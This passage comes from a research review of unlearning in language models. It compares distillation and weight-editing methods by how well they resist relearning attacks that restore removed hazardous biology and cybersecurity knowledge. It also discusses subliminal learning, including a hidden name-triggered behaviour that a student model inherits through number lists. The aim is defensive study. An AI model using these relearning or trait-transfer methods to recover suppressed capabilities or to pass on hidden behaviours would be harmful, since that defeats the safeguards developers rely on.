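The large model and its two smaller helpers can answer users together without distillation. Merchant and Levy distill them, mainly to save compute, into a student that starts from the large model's weights and trains on the forget set. By their formula, with an 8-billion-parameter model, two 1-billion-parameter helpers and ten passes over the forget set, distillation saves compute overall once the model has processed about 130 times as many tokens as the forget set contains. A developer who publishes the weights would have to distill regardless of compute,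 because anyone could run the large model without its helpers.

Merchant and Levy tested the student on TOFU, using a score that combines forgetting, privacy and usefulness. The student scored 0.73, compared with 0.78 for a model retrained without the forget set, 0.67 for both NPO and RMU, and 0.60 for UNDIAL. On forgetting alone, NPO scored 0.57, the retrained model 0.53 and the student 0.51. The student did better overall mainly because of its privacy score, where a high score means behaving like the retrained model.

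The comparison may have been slightly uneven. Merchant and Levy searched learning rates up to 0.00001 for methods that use fine-tuning or distillation, but the winning version of their own student used 0.00004. Either they listed the range incompletely, or they searched a wider range for their student than for the other methods.

They did not run a relearning test either. They sampled many answers to each question and found that the student leaked the forgotten facts no more often than the retrained model did. They also found that the training signal reached every layer and was strongest in the middle ones, which they took as a sign that distillation changes more than the last few layers. But they measured how distillation would initially change the original model's weights, not how quickly an attacker could reverse those changes.

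On current evidence, neither DUET's student nor the one trained by Divergence Decoding should be expected to resist relearning, because the student that started from the original weights and copied a real oracle did not. Researchers could use Divergence Decoding to test this at a larger scale by distilling the same teacher into the original weights and into a fresh model, then running the same attack on both. The test would need to target knowledge from pretraining, because the facts in TOFU are added later and are easier to remove.

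### A distilled model that barely relearned

*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) includes a relearning test for a distillation method that removes visual knowledge from models that process images and text. The attacker trained the unlearned model on 10%, 20% or 30% of the forgotten visual data until convergence. More data brought back more knowledge, but with 20% of the data, accuracy on questions about the forgotten images rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%.

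That rise is surprisingly small. If the attack had only taught the model the 20% of the data it trained on, and the test covered all the forgotten images, accuracy would have risen to about 43% even with no hidden knowledge recovered. Either the test questions did not match what the attacker trained on, or the attack was too weak to teach even new material. Running the same attack on a model that had never seen the images would help distinguish these explanations.

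## Newer weight-level methods that resist relearning

A fresh student resists relearning, but training one takes about as much compute as pretraining. An edit to the existing weights that resisted equally well would make that training unnecessary. The oracle experiment is evidence against edits designed only to improve outputs, but it leaves open whether a developer could do better by controlling how far the weights move, or which of them move.

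### How far the weights move

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied unlearning in image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. They trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 and then made it unlearn 500 atypical pictures of aeroplanes. They chose atypical pictures because a model usually recognises typical ones whether or not it trained on them.

A model retrained without the 500 pictures classified about half of them correctly, and several unlearning methods brought the original model down to about the same level. Fine-tuning on only the retain set, which has none of the removed pictures, then brought the unlearned models back to nearly 100%. The retrained model stayed near 50%, so the retain set could not have taught the models the missing pictures.

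Siddiqui and colleagues found that resistance generally grew with the distance between the original and unlearned weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They tested this idea with two new methods that deliberately increase the distance. One rewards distance while training on the retain set. The other adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and repairs the damage on the retain set, much like UNDO without a teacher. Both resisted relearning far better than the existing methods, but they reduced accuracy on new pictures, and the most resistant models were the least accurate.

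Distance from the original weights can't be the whole explanation for resistance to relearning, though. Swapping two units inside a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves the network's weights away from their original values but doesn't change the function it computes or how fast it relearns.

### Where the change falls

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) give a practical example of the same problem in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They added random noise to the feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct until it was almost as far from the original (a distance of 404) as a model they had unlearned with their own method (443). Accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so the noise had removed very little. But fine-tuning on retain data did not raise it again, so an auditor who looked only at distance and recovery would have called the model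 robust.

They argue that what matters is which weights change. In a linear layer, the gradient for the weight W_ij is proportional to x_j, the input that the weight multiplies. If that input is close to zero on the attacker's text, the attack hardly moves the weight, and an edit made there survives. Chen and colleagues therefore give each weight two scores:

F_ij = |W_ij| · f_j / r_j  and  R_ij = |W_ij| · r_j / f_j

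Here f_j and r_j are the typical sizes of input j on forget text and retain text. A high F marks a weight as critical to the forget data, and a high R marks it as critical to the retain data. With D for the list of squared weight changes, their measure, the forget–retain alignment gap (FRAG), is

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

No entry is negative, so the cosine ranges from 0, when the two lists share no non-zero positions, to 1, when they are proportional. If two weights of size 1 have typical inputs of 2 and 1 on forget text and 1 and 2 on retain text, then F = (2, 0.5) and R = (0.5, 2). Editing only the first weight gives a gap of 0.97 − 0.24 = 0.73, while changing both equally gives a gap of 0, however large the change.

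Chen and colleagues tested both measures on 30 unlearned versions of Llama 3.2, with 1 or 3 billion parameters, using the invented authors in TOFU. The attacker trained on forget and retain data together. The rank correlation with the amount of forgotten text that returned was −0.78 for the gap and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would mean that a model with a higher score always regained less. Six of the 30 models came from Chen and colleagues' own method, which sets forget-critical weights to zero. Without those six, the correlations were −0.74 for the gap and −0.10 for distance.

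The gap is clearly the better predictor here, but much of its success may come from separating the methods that prune weights from the rest. The pruning methods scored roughly a hundred or more times as high as the others, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gap ranks the others only coarsely. TOFU's facts are also added late, and such facts are the easiest to unlearn. On WMDP, Chen and colleagues' pruned Qwen model stayed at about 42% cybersecurity accuracy after fine-tuning on retain data, but pruning had cut its MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 66.8%.

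Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, measured the influence of individual neurons instead of weights, multiplying each neuron's activation by its effect on the probability of the unwanted answer. After standard unlearning, influences against the answer had grown more than influences in favour of it had shrunk, which suggests that the methods had mostly suppressed the answer instead of removing what produced it. They therefore modified the unlearning method GradDiff to penalise growth in the influences against the answer. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, retraining on 30% of the forgotten facts about celebrities then brought back 14% of the rest, compared with 55% after unmodified GradDiff. In Qwen2.5, the figures were 29% and 43%.

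### What each account predicts for a fresh student

If distance from the original weights explains resistance to relearning, a fresh student should be very hard to restore. Its distance from the original is √2 (about 1.4) times the overall size of the original's weights, assuming its own weights are unrelated to them and have the same overall size. UNDO with α = 0.6 and little noise starts only 0.6 times that size away. Resistance should therefore rise with α and be greatest for a fresh student, which is roughly what Lee and colleagues found. Tran and Woo point out that enough rounds of mixing noise into the weights would make them resemble those of a newly initialised network, so editing weights and starting fresh lie on a continuum.

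The old-weights student from the oracle experiment would be a good test of this account. It relearned fast after training for as long as the reference model had. If that training also moved its weights a long way, the distance did not prevent fast relearning. The saved models would be enough to measure how far the weights moved.

The alignment gap seems to predict the opposite, although the measure doesn't really apply to a fresh student, because unit 7 in a fresh network has no connection with unit 7 in the original. The student differs from the original in every weight, regardless of which data the weight was used for, so its gap should be close to zero, like that of the noised Qwen model. UNDO is harder for the account to explain. Its shrunken weights keep their old roles, so the measure should apply, and shrinking them all in proportion should also leave the gap near zero, yet more shrinking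 gave more resistance.

Chen and colleagues did not test fresh or shrunken students, and the two accounts may describe different routes to the same result. The gap measures only the first route, in which a developer erases the weights responsible for the capability and leaves the others alone. In the second, the developer damages all the weights and then trains the model to imitate a teacher that doesn't show the capability.

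### Collapse of Irrelevant Representations

CIR takes the first route. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* attributes fast relearning to edits that damage representations shared with harmless text, which training on an attacker's data can then repair. In a small Llama model, the update for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" overlapped heavily with the update for Spain and Madrid, and disrupted that fact 84% as strongly as the Paris fact.

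As in Dolgova and colleagues' proof, the effect of one example's update on another depends on the dot product of their activations. Suppose the activation is (3, 1, 0) for the sentence about France and (3, 0, 1) for the one about Spain, where the first number represents something they share, such as being about capitals. An update computed on France changes the layer's output for France in proportion to 3·3 + 1·1 = 10, and for Spain in proportion to 3·3 = 9. If we set the shared number to zero before computing the update, the effect becomes 1 for France and 0 for Spain.

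In a real model, the shared part is not a single number. CIR estimates it by finding the directions along which activations on the forget text vary most, known as principal components. It removes the average direction and the top 24 components v_k from each activation a:

a′ = a − Σ (a · v_k) v_k

It does the same to the layer's output gradients with 36 components, and recomputes the components after every pass through the forget text. The loss also acts inside the model:

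L = max(0, m · m₀) / (average size of m₀)²

Here m₀ is the original output of a feed-forward block and m is the current one. The loss reaches zero when the two are at right angles. CIR's developers first tried losses on the final outputs. The best of these stopped the model from recalling a harmful answer, but not from recognising it in a multiple-choice question.

The CIR experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and a filtered set of WMDP questions, 112 on biology and 165 on cybersecurity, with three short sentences per question as the forget text. Unlearning stopped once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. The attacker then trained for 100 epochs on 80% of the facts, and the score was the peak accuracy on the remaining 20%. CIR lowered accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the best competing method in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity, even though the competing methods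 could raise the Wikipedia loss by 3%. Such ratios are large whenever the competing method barely lowers accuracy, so the accuracies themselves are more informative. Another team has since measured them.

CIR's biology run took about four minutes on one A100 GPU, excluding evaluations, while UNDO took about 7 hours on a faster GPU to distill a model a quarter the size. CIR's running time grows with the number of facts, at about two seconds each, and covering all hazardous biology would require orders of magnitude more facts, according to the CIR paper. UNDO's running time depends mainly on how much of the model needs repair.

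CIR also assumes that what the forget texts have in common is harmless. The assumption is reasonable for separate facts, but CIR's developers say it fails for tendencies such as deceptiveness. It would probably fail for Korean too, because the strongest components of a Korean corpus are likely to include much of what the model needs to handle Korean, and CIR would protect those components.

### Unlearning along minor components

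*Minor Component Unlearning* (MCU) applies a similar projection to the loss. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, which introduced MCU, tracked how activations changed during unlearning and relearning. Ordinary unlearning mostly changed activations along the few directions with the highest variance, and a relearning attack often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along low-variance directions, the minor components, survived much better.

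A simplified analysis of training gives the share of the change that an attack reverses along component k:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

Here σ_k² is the variance along that component, T is the number of attack steps and c is a constant. An attack that has reversed 90% of the change along one component has reversed only about 2% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. The formula alone implies delay rather than removal, since a hundred times as many steps would reverse 90% of the change along the lower-variance component too. MCU's developers argue separately that gradients along minor components cancel out across a batch, so even a very long attack could not reliably rebuild those components.

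MCU removes the average direction and the top components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss acts mostly on minor components. The team tested MCU with and without CIR on Llama-3.1-8B, using the held-out facts test. The base method is CIR's loss without its projections. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the attack.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | Dates of events |
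|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.3% → 55.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| Base with MCU | 29.1% → 57.5% | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| Base with CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| Base with CIR and MCU | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 31.6% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

The original model scored 64.0%, 57.6% and 68.4%, and guessing gives 25%. With both methods, biology accuracy after the attack was close to guessing, and MMLU accuracy fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%. No weight-level method discussed earlier did nearly as well in a held-out facts test.

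CIR accounts for most of the resistance to relearning. MCU alone barely helped, and biology accuracy still returned to 47.6% when CIR was combined with RMU's loss. MCU's extra gain seems to come specifically from avoiding the dominant directions, because removing the same number of middle or random directions gave almost no improvement in biology.

The difference between 29.7% and 26.4% is hard to interpret. An 80/20 split of such small question sets leaves only a few dozen questions to score, so one question can be worth about 3 points. Results also varied with the number of directions removed. Removing two left biology accuracy at 36.7% after the attack, a worse result than CIR alone, while settings from 4 to 32 gave between 24.2% and 26.4%. The drop from nearly 60% to under 30% is far too large to be noise of this kind.

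### JensUn

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, took almost the opposite approach, with a loss that concerns only outputs. JensUn trains the model to answer forget questions with "No idea" and to keep its original predictions on retain questions. It measures both with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

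JensUn's forget loss never exceeds ln 2, and its training signal is small at first. If the model gives the first token of the refusal a probability q, the size of the training signal is 2(1 − q) with KL divergence and q(1 − q) · ln[(1 + q)/q] with JensUn. At q = 0.001, that is about 2 for KL divergence and 0.007 for JensUn. KL divergence therefore changes the model sharply before the retain loss has anything to correct, and Singh and colleagues found that the model never recovered from the early damage.

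The JensUn paper tests the removal of 100 facts about five little-known historical topics, among them the Cod Wars and the Battle of Talas, from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The evaluation uses 15 wordings of each question, with and without other answered questions in the prompt, and counts a fact as remembered if any answer is right. By this measure, the original model got 76% of the facts right and the JensUn model 0%.

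Relearning after JensUn depended on how long unlearning lasted. After the default 200 steps, fine-tuning on the retain set raised the score to 23%. After 400 steps, the score reached only 3%, compared with 23% for RMU and 53% for GradDiff. In a stronger attack on JensUn, Singh and colleagues retrained on the forgotten facts from two topics and scored the other three. The score was 5% after 200 steps and 15% (9 of 60 facts) after 1,000.

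Some of those nine may be lucky guesses, since the model gets up to 30 chances at each fact. Singh and colleagues had no comparison model that had never learned the facts, which would have shown how often guesses succeed. However, the 200-step model scored 0% while still holding facts that harmless training could bring out. The extra 200 steps may have removed those facts, or they may have made the habit of answering "No idea" harder to undo.

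A multiple-choice test after relearning would help to decide, because open questions test only recall, and the results with CIR suggest that losses on outputs can block recall while leaving recognition intact. Scale may also be a problem. In a separate experiment with another small model, doubling the number of famous people to forget from 10 to 20, with the same settings, raised the share of questions the model could still answer from 6.1% to 16.9%.

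### Why these results and UNDO's can't be ranked together

| | UNDO, synthetic tasks | UNDO, WMDP | CIR and MCU | JensUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.1 or 0.3 billion | 2 billion | 8 billion | 3 billion |
| Target | Korean, or multiplication and division | Hazardous subject areas | Selected facts | 100 facts |
| Attacker trains on | The same ability | The same subject area | 80% of the facts | Facts from two topics |
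| Test covers | The same ability | The subject area | The other 20% | Facts from three other topics |
| Filtered model for comparison | Yes | No | No | No |

UNDO's attackers teach the model what the test measures, so its scores would rise even if unlearning had removed the capability completely. In the other tests, a model that has fully lost the capability should stay near guessing however long the attack continues. An accuracy of 26.4% in the held-out facts test and a return to 50% in arithmetic, which even the oracle reached, could both indicate complete removal.

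Nobody has shown that CIR would slow an attacker who trains on hazardous biology in general, as Lee and colleagues did when they attacked UNDO. Such an attacker may not need any particular removed fact, and CIR deliberately preserves the general biology that makes new facts easy to learn. Lee and colleagues did not hold facts back in their WMDP attacks, so their results don't show how many specific facts survive UNDO's shrinking.

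The limits on damage also differ. CIR stopped when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, while UNDO lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88 points on average. CIR might have removed more with a higher limit, though raising it to 1% helped little.

Few of these results have been checked by outside teams. The figures for MCU and JensUn come from the teams that developed them, while the MCU team's rerun of CIR provides a partial outside check. The rerun confirmed strong resistance in biology, but in cybersecurity the relearning attack raised accuracy from 20.2% to 37.2%. CIR's developers suspect that some of the cybersecurity questions are easy to guess. Among the questions the attack helped with, the correct answer was the longest option 52% of the time. A further test that needs little compute would be to damage the weights slightly before relearning, which is how Lee and colleagues exposed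 RepNoise's weakness.

### A test that would allow a ranking

A fair comparison needs one model that contains both kinds of target. Researchers could pretrain a model of a few hundred million parameters on ordinary text, with invented people's birth years and multiplication problems mixed in from the start. Spreading the birth years through pretraining avoids the weakness of facts added late. The model is also small enough that they could practically train an oracle, a second model trained for equally long without either target.

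They would then apply CIR, CIR with MCU, JensUn, UNDO and Unlearn-and-Distill to copies of the trained model, with the same limit on damage to everything else. To test the birth years, the attacker would retrain each model on some people's birth years and try to recover the others. To test multiplication, the attacker would train each model on new problems, and the researchers would compare the number of steps it needs to reach a given accuracy with the number the oracle needs. They would also report how much compute each method used.

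If CIR matched the oracle on birth years, a developer who wants to remove specific facts would not need to train a fresh model. Multiplication would be a harder test, because different problems rely on mostly the same skills. If CIR failed on multiplication and the fresh student did not, that would show a benefit of the additional training.

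## Whether hidden knowledge passes through the outputs

The additional training of a fresh student is worthwhile only if the teacher's hidden capability does not pass to it. The team that developed UNDO compares the student to a pupil who learns no algebra because the teacher pretends not to know it. But a student model receives much more information than that pupil does, because at every position in the training text it gets the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens the teacher would almost never choose.

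### Two trials with children's stories

In two of the team's informal trials, the capability passed from teacher to student. Both trials used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one, the team made a small model unlearn how to write stories involving trees, then distilled that model into a student, which relearned the ability quickly. In the other, the teacher was an ordinary model that had unlearned nothing, and the team left the forget data out of the distillation text. The student still performed well on the forget data.

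The ordinary teacher's knowledge of trees wasn't hidden. A model that can write about trees gives "tree" a high probability wherever a tree would fit, such as after "The bird flew up into the". If the story continues with "sky", the student still receives the teacher's probability for "tree". Filtering trees out of the text therefore doesn't remove the information about them in the teacher's probabilities.

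The student of the unlearned teacher is more worrying, because its teacher no longer showed the ability. If this student started from random weights, as in the main experiments, any head start came through the outputs. The suppression may have been too weak, or the student may have learned so much about birds, branches and climbing that it needed little more to acquire the ability. A model trained on filtered stories might also have that related knowledge. The team says filtering would have prevented the fast relearning, but described the trial without giving numbers.

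Leaving out the forget text did work for Korean. The team expects the result to depend on how similar the forget text's contexts are to those of the retained text. After half an English sentence, a bilingual model assigns little probability to a Korean word, so its outputs on English text contain little Korean even without suppression. Hazardous biology shares its contexts with ordinary biology, so it is more like the trees. Korean may therefore be an unusually easy case.

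### What a harmless sentence can reveal

One member of the team gave the example of a company with data centres in two places, one public (here called Eastbrook) and one secret (Northfield). A developer who wants a model to forget Northfield removes every sentence about it from the distillation text but keeps "The company's data centre is in Eastbrook".

Suppose that just before the place name, an ordinary teacher gives Eastbrook a probability of 0.55 and Northfield 0.40, while the untrained student gives both almost zero. The training signal for Northfield is the student's probability minus the teacher's, about −0.40, so the next training step raises Northfield's score. Training on the real sentence would lower that score, because the next word is Eastbrook. A student trained on the ordinary teacher's probabilities therefore learns both locations from a sentence that names only one.

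Whether a suppressed teacher passes on the secret depends largely on how far the suppression goes. The secret and harmless sentences are identical up to the place name, so unlearning should change the prediction at the point where the secret would leak. Suppose it lowers the probability of Northfield to 0.001, but every other town is at 0.0001 or less. The teacher would almost never name Northfield, yet a student that copied the probabilities exactly would rank it second. Forward KL penalizes the student only slightly for failing to copy such a small probability, but a long distillation run may include many sentences that carry the same hint.

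Fabien Roger suspects that RMU roughly makes a model produce noise on text that looks harmful and leaves its behavior otherwise unchanged. If so, a student trained on an RMU teacher's outputs on harmless text would learn whatever the original model would have taught it, including any hidden knowledge that leaks through. Unlearning the teacher would then protect the student no better than filtering the distillation text. Roger was only about 60% confident in this. A member of the team guessed that small differences in the teacher's probabilities on harmless text do matter, but they had not tested this.

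*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) gives Roger's view some indirect support. It trained classifiers to recognise unlearned models from their answers. NPO worsened answers even on prompts unrelated to the forget set, which made these models easier to recognise. RMU left much weaker traces on general prompts. However, sampled answers can look alike while the probabilities behind them differ. Recognising that a model has unlearned something is also different from recovering what it unlearned.

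### Recovering held-out answers from probabilities

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) measured this kind of leakage in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, using a task where no general rule could supply the missing answers. They randomly assigned one of three labels to each of a set of random points in a plane and trained a small teacher network to memorise them all. They then trained a student network on 60% of the points and tested it on the other 40%. The student got about 50% right when trained on the teacher's probabilities, but about 30%, no better than guessing, when trained on the labels alone.

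A linear model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let its score for a point (x₁, x₂) be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with a positive score meaning yes. The teacher gives yes a probability of 0.88 at (1, 0) and 0.62 at (1, 1). These probabilities correspond to scores of 2 and 0.5, so w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1.5. A student trained on them can recover both weights and so match the teacher's answer of no at (0, 1), a point that was not in its training data. If the student had been given only the label "yes" for each of the two points, w₂ could have been positive or negative, and the answer at (0, 1) would have been undetermined.

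A student with more weights needs more equations to solve for them. In one experiment, the student had 1,600 weights and received the teacher's scores on 80% of the memorised points, so it could solve for every weight once the teacher had memorised 2,000 points. A linear model of this size can memorise random yes-or-no labels for about 3,200 points. When the teacher had memorised between 2,000 and about 3,200 points, the student could recover all the held-out labels. With fewer points, it could recover only some. In networks with a hidden layer, Behrens and Zdeborová found that held-out accuracy jumped suddenly once the student had enough probabilities to identify the teacher's whole function.

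They also trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The teacher saw 3,830 of the 12,769 possible problems, and in some runs they stopped its training before it had learned the rule. Students of these teachers, trained at a temperature of 10, did better on held-out problems that the teacher had memorised than on problems it had never seen. With enough training examples, the students got every held-out memorised problem right and did about as well as the teacher on the others, so they had copied the teacher's memorised answers without learning to add.

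At a temperature of 0.1, the probabilities resembled plain labels, and the student's performance no longer depended on the teacher. This supports the earlier suspicion that raising the temperature to speed up distillation would also increase leakage.

The choice of distillation data also affects how much hidden knowledge reaches the student. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (Michel, Wang et al., 2026) trained image classifiers on two domains each and distilled them on images from only one. The student learned only that domain. When the researchers added images from a domain unfamiliar to the teachers, the student also gained some knowledge of the teacher's other domain. They think a teacher's uncertainty about unfamiliar images exposes more general knowledge. If the same is true of language models, unusual documents in a distillation corpus could leak more hidden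 knowledge than typical ones.

All these teachers could still answer the held-out questions, so a student that copied one perfectly would learn those answers. A student that perfectly copied a suppressed teacher would also copy the suppression. These experiments are therefore strong evidence against distilling an ordinary teacher on filtered text, but weaker evidence against Unlearn-and-Distill, which also trains the student directly on the teacher's suppressed answers.

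### Subliminal learning

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that distillation can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Alex Cloud also worked on UNDO.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) repeated the basic experiment with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave a model an instruction that made it favour an animal, then had it continue short lists of numbers. They kept 30,000 answers containing only whole numbers below 1,000 and fine-tuned an unbiased copy of the original model on them. When asked about its preferences, this copy named the animal more often than before.

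*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses an even simpler experiment by Cloud's team. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits, but its network has spare outputs that nobody trains. A student with the same initial weights learns to copy only the spare outputs, on images of random noise. Although the student has never seen a digit or a label, it can then classify digits much better than chance.

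Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the shared initial weights. Suppose that the teacher takes one small training step Δ towards the trait. Its outputs on any unrelated input change by about JΔ, where J lists how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student starts from the same weights and takes a gradient step of size η to match those outputs, its weights change by

η · JᵀJΔ

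The dot product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. Copying the teacher on any input therefore never moves the student against the teacher's step. Because Δ points opposite to the gradient of the trait's loss, the student's loss on the trait falls or stays the same.

For example, suppose one weight, u, determines the trait, and the answer to an unrelated question is u + v, where v is another weight. Training the teacher raises u by 0.1, and therefore raises its unrelated answer by 0.1. A student that starts with the same weights and learns only the unrelated answer raises u and v by 0.05 each, so it acquires half of the teacher's change in the trait. If the student were a different network whose unrelated answer was v − u, it would match the teacher's answer by raising v and lowering u, which would move it away from the trait.

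Hadley and Gultepe's results fit this explanation. When they added the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, the shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. They conclude that much of the signal travels through accidental connections shared by the two models. UNDO perturbs only the student, which should make its accidental connections less like the teacher's.

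### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In the digit experiment, Li, Ying and colleagues found that shared initial weights were strictly necessary. Both results suggest that a fresh student would not inherit its teacher's hidden knowledge, but in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found exceptions among small language models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They measured the probability that a student would name the teacher's favourite animal. The students in the table learned from the teacher's number lists, and the control students learned from lists generated by unbiased models.

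| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The median covers only the runs that beat every control, so it overstates the typical effect. But the effect does not seem to be due to chance. Among Pythia pairs with different initial weights and data order, 5,010 runs beat every control, whereas chance would produce more than 586 only 5% of the time. Transfer therefore does not require shared initial weights, but it is usually slight without them. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer between different models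 than within the same one.

In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, closer to UNDO, students learned from the teacher's probabilities. The training text never mentioned the favourite animal, but related words still appeared among the teacher's ten most likely tokens over a hundred times as often as among the original model's. When the researchers removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, transfer fell sharply, although some remained when teacher and student were the same model. Most of the preference had therefore passed through visible probabilities for words the text never used, as the secret did in the data-centre example, and suppression should weaken that route.

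However, a test of the teacher's behaviour may not show how much it will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers on documents that stated the preference at the beginning and others on documents that stated it at the end. Both groups were about equally biased, but the teachers that saw the preference stated at the beginning passed on much less of it. By analogy, two unlearned teachers with equally low forget accuracy might produce students that relearn at different speeds.

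### Skills and triggers

A favourite animal is a much simpler trait than the ability to multiply. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed shift in its activations. If subliminal learning were limited to such shifts, it would be unlikely to pass a complex skill to the student.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested skills directly with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which correctly counted how often a letter appeared in a list of words 27.3% of the time. They trained a teacher to do this with 97.6% accuracy and collected 11,000 of its answers to unrelated instructions, after removing anything about counting letters or spelling. A student trained on those answers reached 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts scored 26.6%. When the researchers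 adjusted only the attention layers in both teacher and student, the teacher reached 95.2% and the student 59.8%. A steering vector optimised for the task reached only 48.8%, so the student that scored 59.8% had learned more than that vector could supply.

Since the original model could already count letters sometimes, the training may have strengthened an existing ability. To test a completely new skill, the team taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions explain. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to reach 0.92. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text, without digits or words from the task, reached 0.38. The best linear formula scored 0.27, so the student had learned part of the nonlinear pattern. Another student, trained on the teacher's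 sampled words instead of its probabilities, scored 0.00, although it learned to answer with four numbers.

The letter-counting student resembles an UNDO student, which keeps traces of the old weights. The random-network task resembles the case of a capability the student never had, and there the student learned the skill only from the teacher's probabilities. Lee and colleagues' students also learn from probabilities. In all of these experiments, however, teacher and student came from the same pretrained model.

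In a third experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French only when a prompt contained a female name, then distilled it into a student using lists of numbers. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. It had acquired both the behaviour and its trigger, although the lists contained neither. Similarly, if an unlearned model answers normal questions with noise but still reveals the hidden knowledge when given an unusual prompt, its student might inherit that weakness.

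Such an inheritance could be hard to detect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for finding and blocking subliminal traits without knowing in advance what they are. The method assumes that the teacher expresses the trait consistently across tasks, and the paper leaves behaviours with triggers to future work.

### A teacher that hides the capability

All the teachers in these subliminal-learning studies display the trait under some prompt, whereas a well-suppressed teacher should not display it under any. The toy model a·b·x shows why this difference could matter. Suppression sets a to zero and leaves b large. While a is zero, changing b has no effect on the output, so the teacher's outputs carry no information about b, and training on them does not push a student to rebuild it. If suppression leaves a slightly above zero, the outputs depend slightly on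 b and carry a weak signal about it.

A student may also learn b because it needs b to give harmless answers, but this is leakage only in a loose sense, since a model trained on filtered data would learn b too.

A teacher trained to avoid a subject might still pass on something about it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), a teacher that loved cats and one that hated them had largely the same effect, which was to make cats more prominent in their students. An unlearned teacher also treats its forgotten subject differently from other subjects, so its student might become more sensitive to that subject. But the paper did not test unlearned teachers, and a student could become more sensitive to biology without learning how to make a weapon.

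Lee and colleagues appear to be the only team to have published relearning tests on fresh language models trained on the outputs of suppressed teachers. Some of these students resisted relearning almost as well as models trained on filtered data, which suggests that a well-suppressed teacher passes on little hidden knowledge, though leakage may explain RMU's weaker result in arithmetic.

### Leftover weights or leakage

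An UNDO student could recover the capability from its initial weights or from the outputs it trains on. It starts as a shrunken, noised copy of the suppressed model, so some of the old ability may survive in its weights. The suppressed model's outputs may also leak some of the ability. Because the student starts from that model's weights, it might be able to use a faint signal in the outputs that a fresh student could not.

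The mathematics of subliminal learning suggests that this could matter when the damage is slight. With little noise, the student's weights differ from the teacher's by about α times the teacher's weights. Small steps to match the teacher's outputs then move the student back towards the suppressed model, at least along directions that affect those outputs. At α = 0.6, the models are too far apart for this argument to be reliable.

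Lee and colleagues found that students with higher α relearned more slowly. They used the same suppressed teachers throughout, so a change in the teachers' outputs can't explain the trend. But a higher α both erases more of the student's old ability and makes the student less like its teacher. It should therefore reduce both the ability left in the student's weights and any ability that passes through the teacher's outputs because the two models share weights. The published experiments don't separate these effects.

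Four students of the same size, trained on the same text, could separate them:

| Student's starting weights | Oracle as teacher | Suppressed model as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Neither source | Leakage only |
| Noised copy of the suppressed model | Leftover weights only | Both sources |

Lee and colleagues trained three of these students, and the only one missing is the noised copy with the oracle as its teacher. If it relearned as fast as the UNDO student, leftover weights would explain most of the relearning. If it relearned more slowly, the suppressed teacher's outputs must have helped the UNDO student. If the choice of teacher mattered more for the noised copies than for the fresh students, shared weights were probably increasing the amount of knowledge that passed through the outputs.

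Ideally, the oracle would be the noise-trained one proposed earlier. Otherwise, differences in how the students learned to respond to forget-set text could be mistaken for leakage.

The right fix depends on where the student's hidden knowledge comes from. If it comes from leftover weights, the developer needs a higher α or a fresh start, either of which means more training. If the teacher's outputs pass it even to a fresh student, damaging the student's weights further will not help, and the developer has to suppress the knowledge more thoroughly in the teacher before distillation.

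## Leaving the capability out during training

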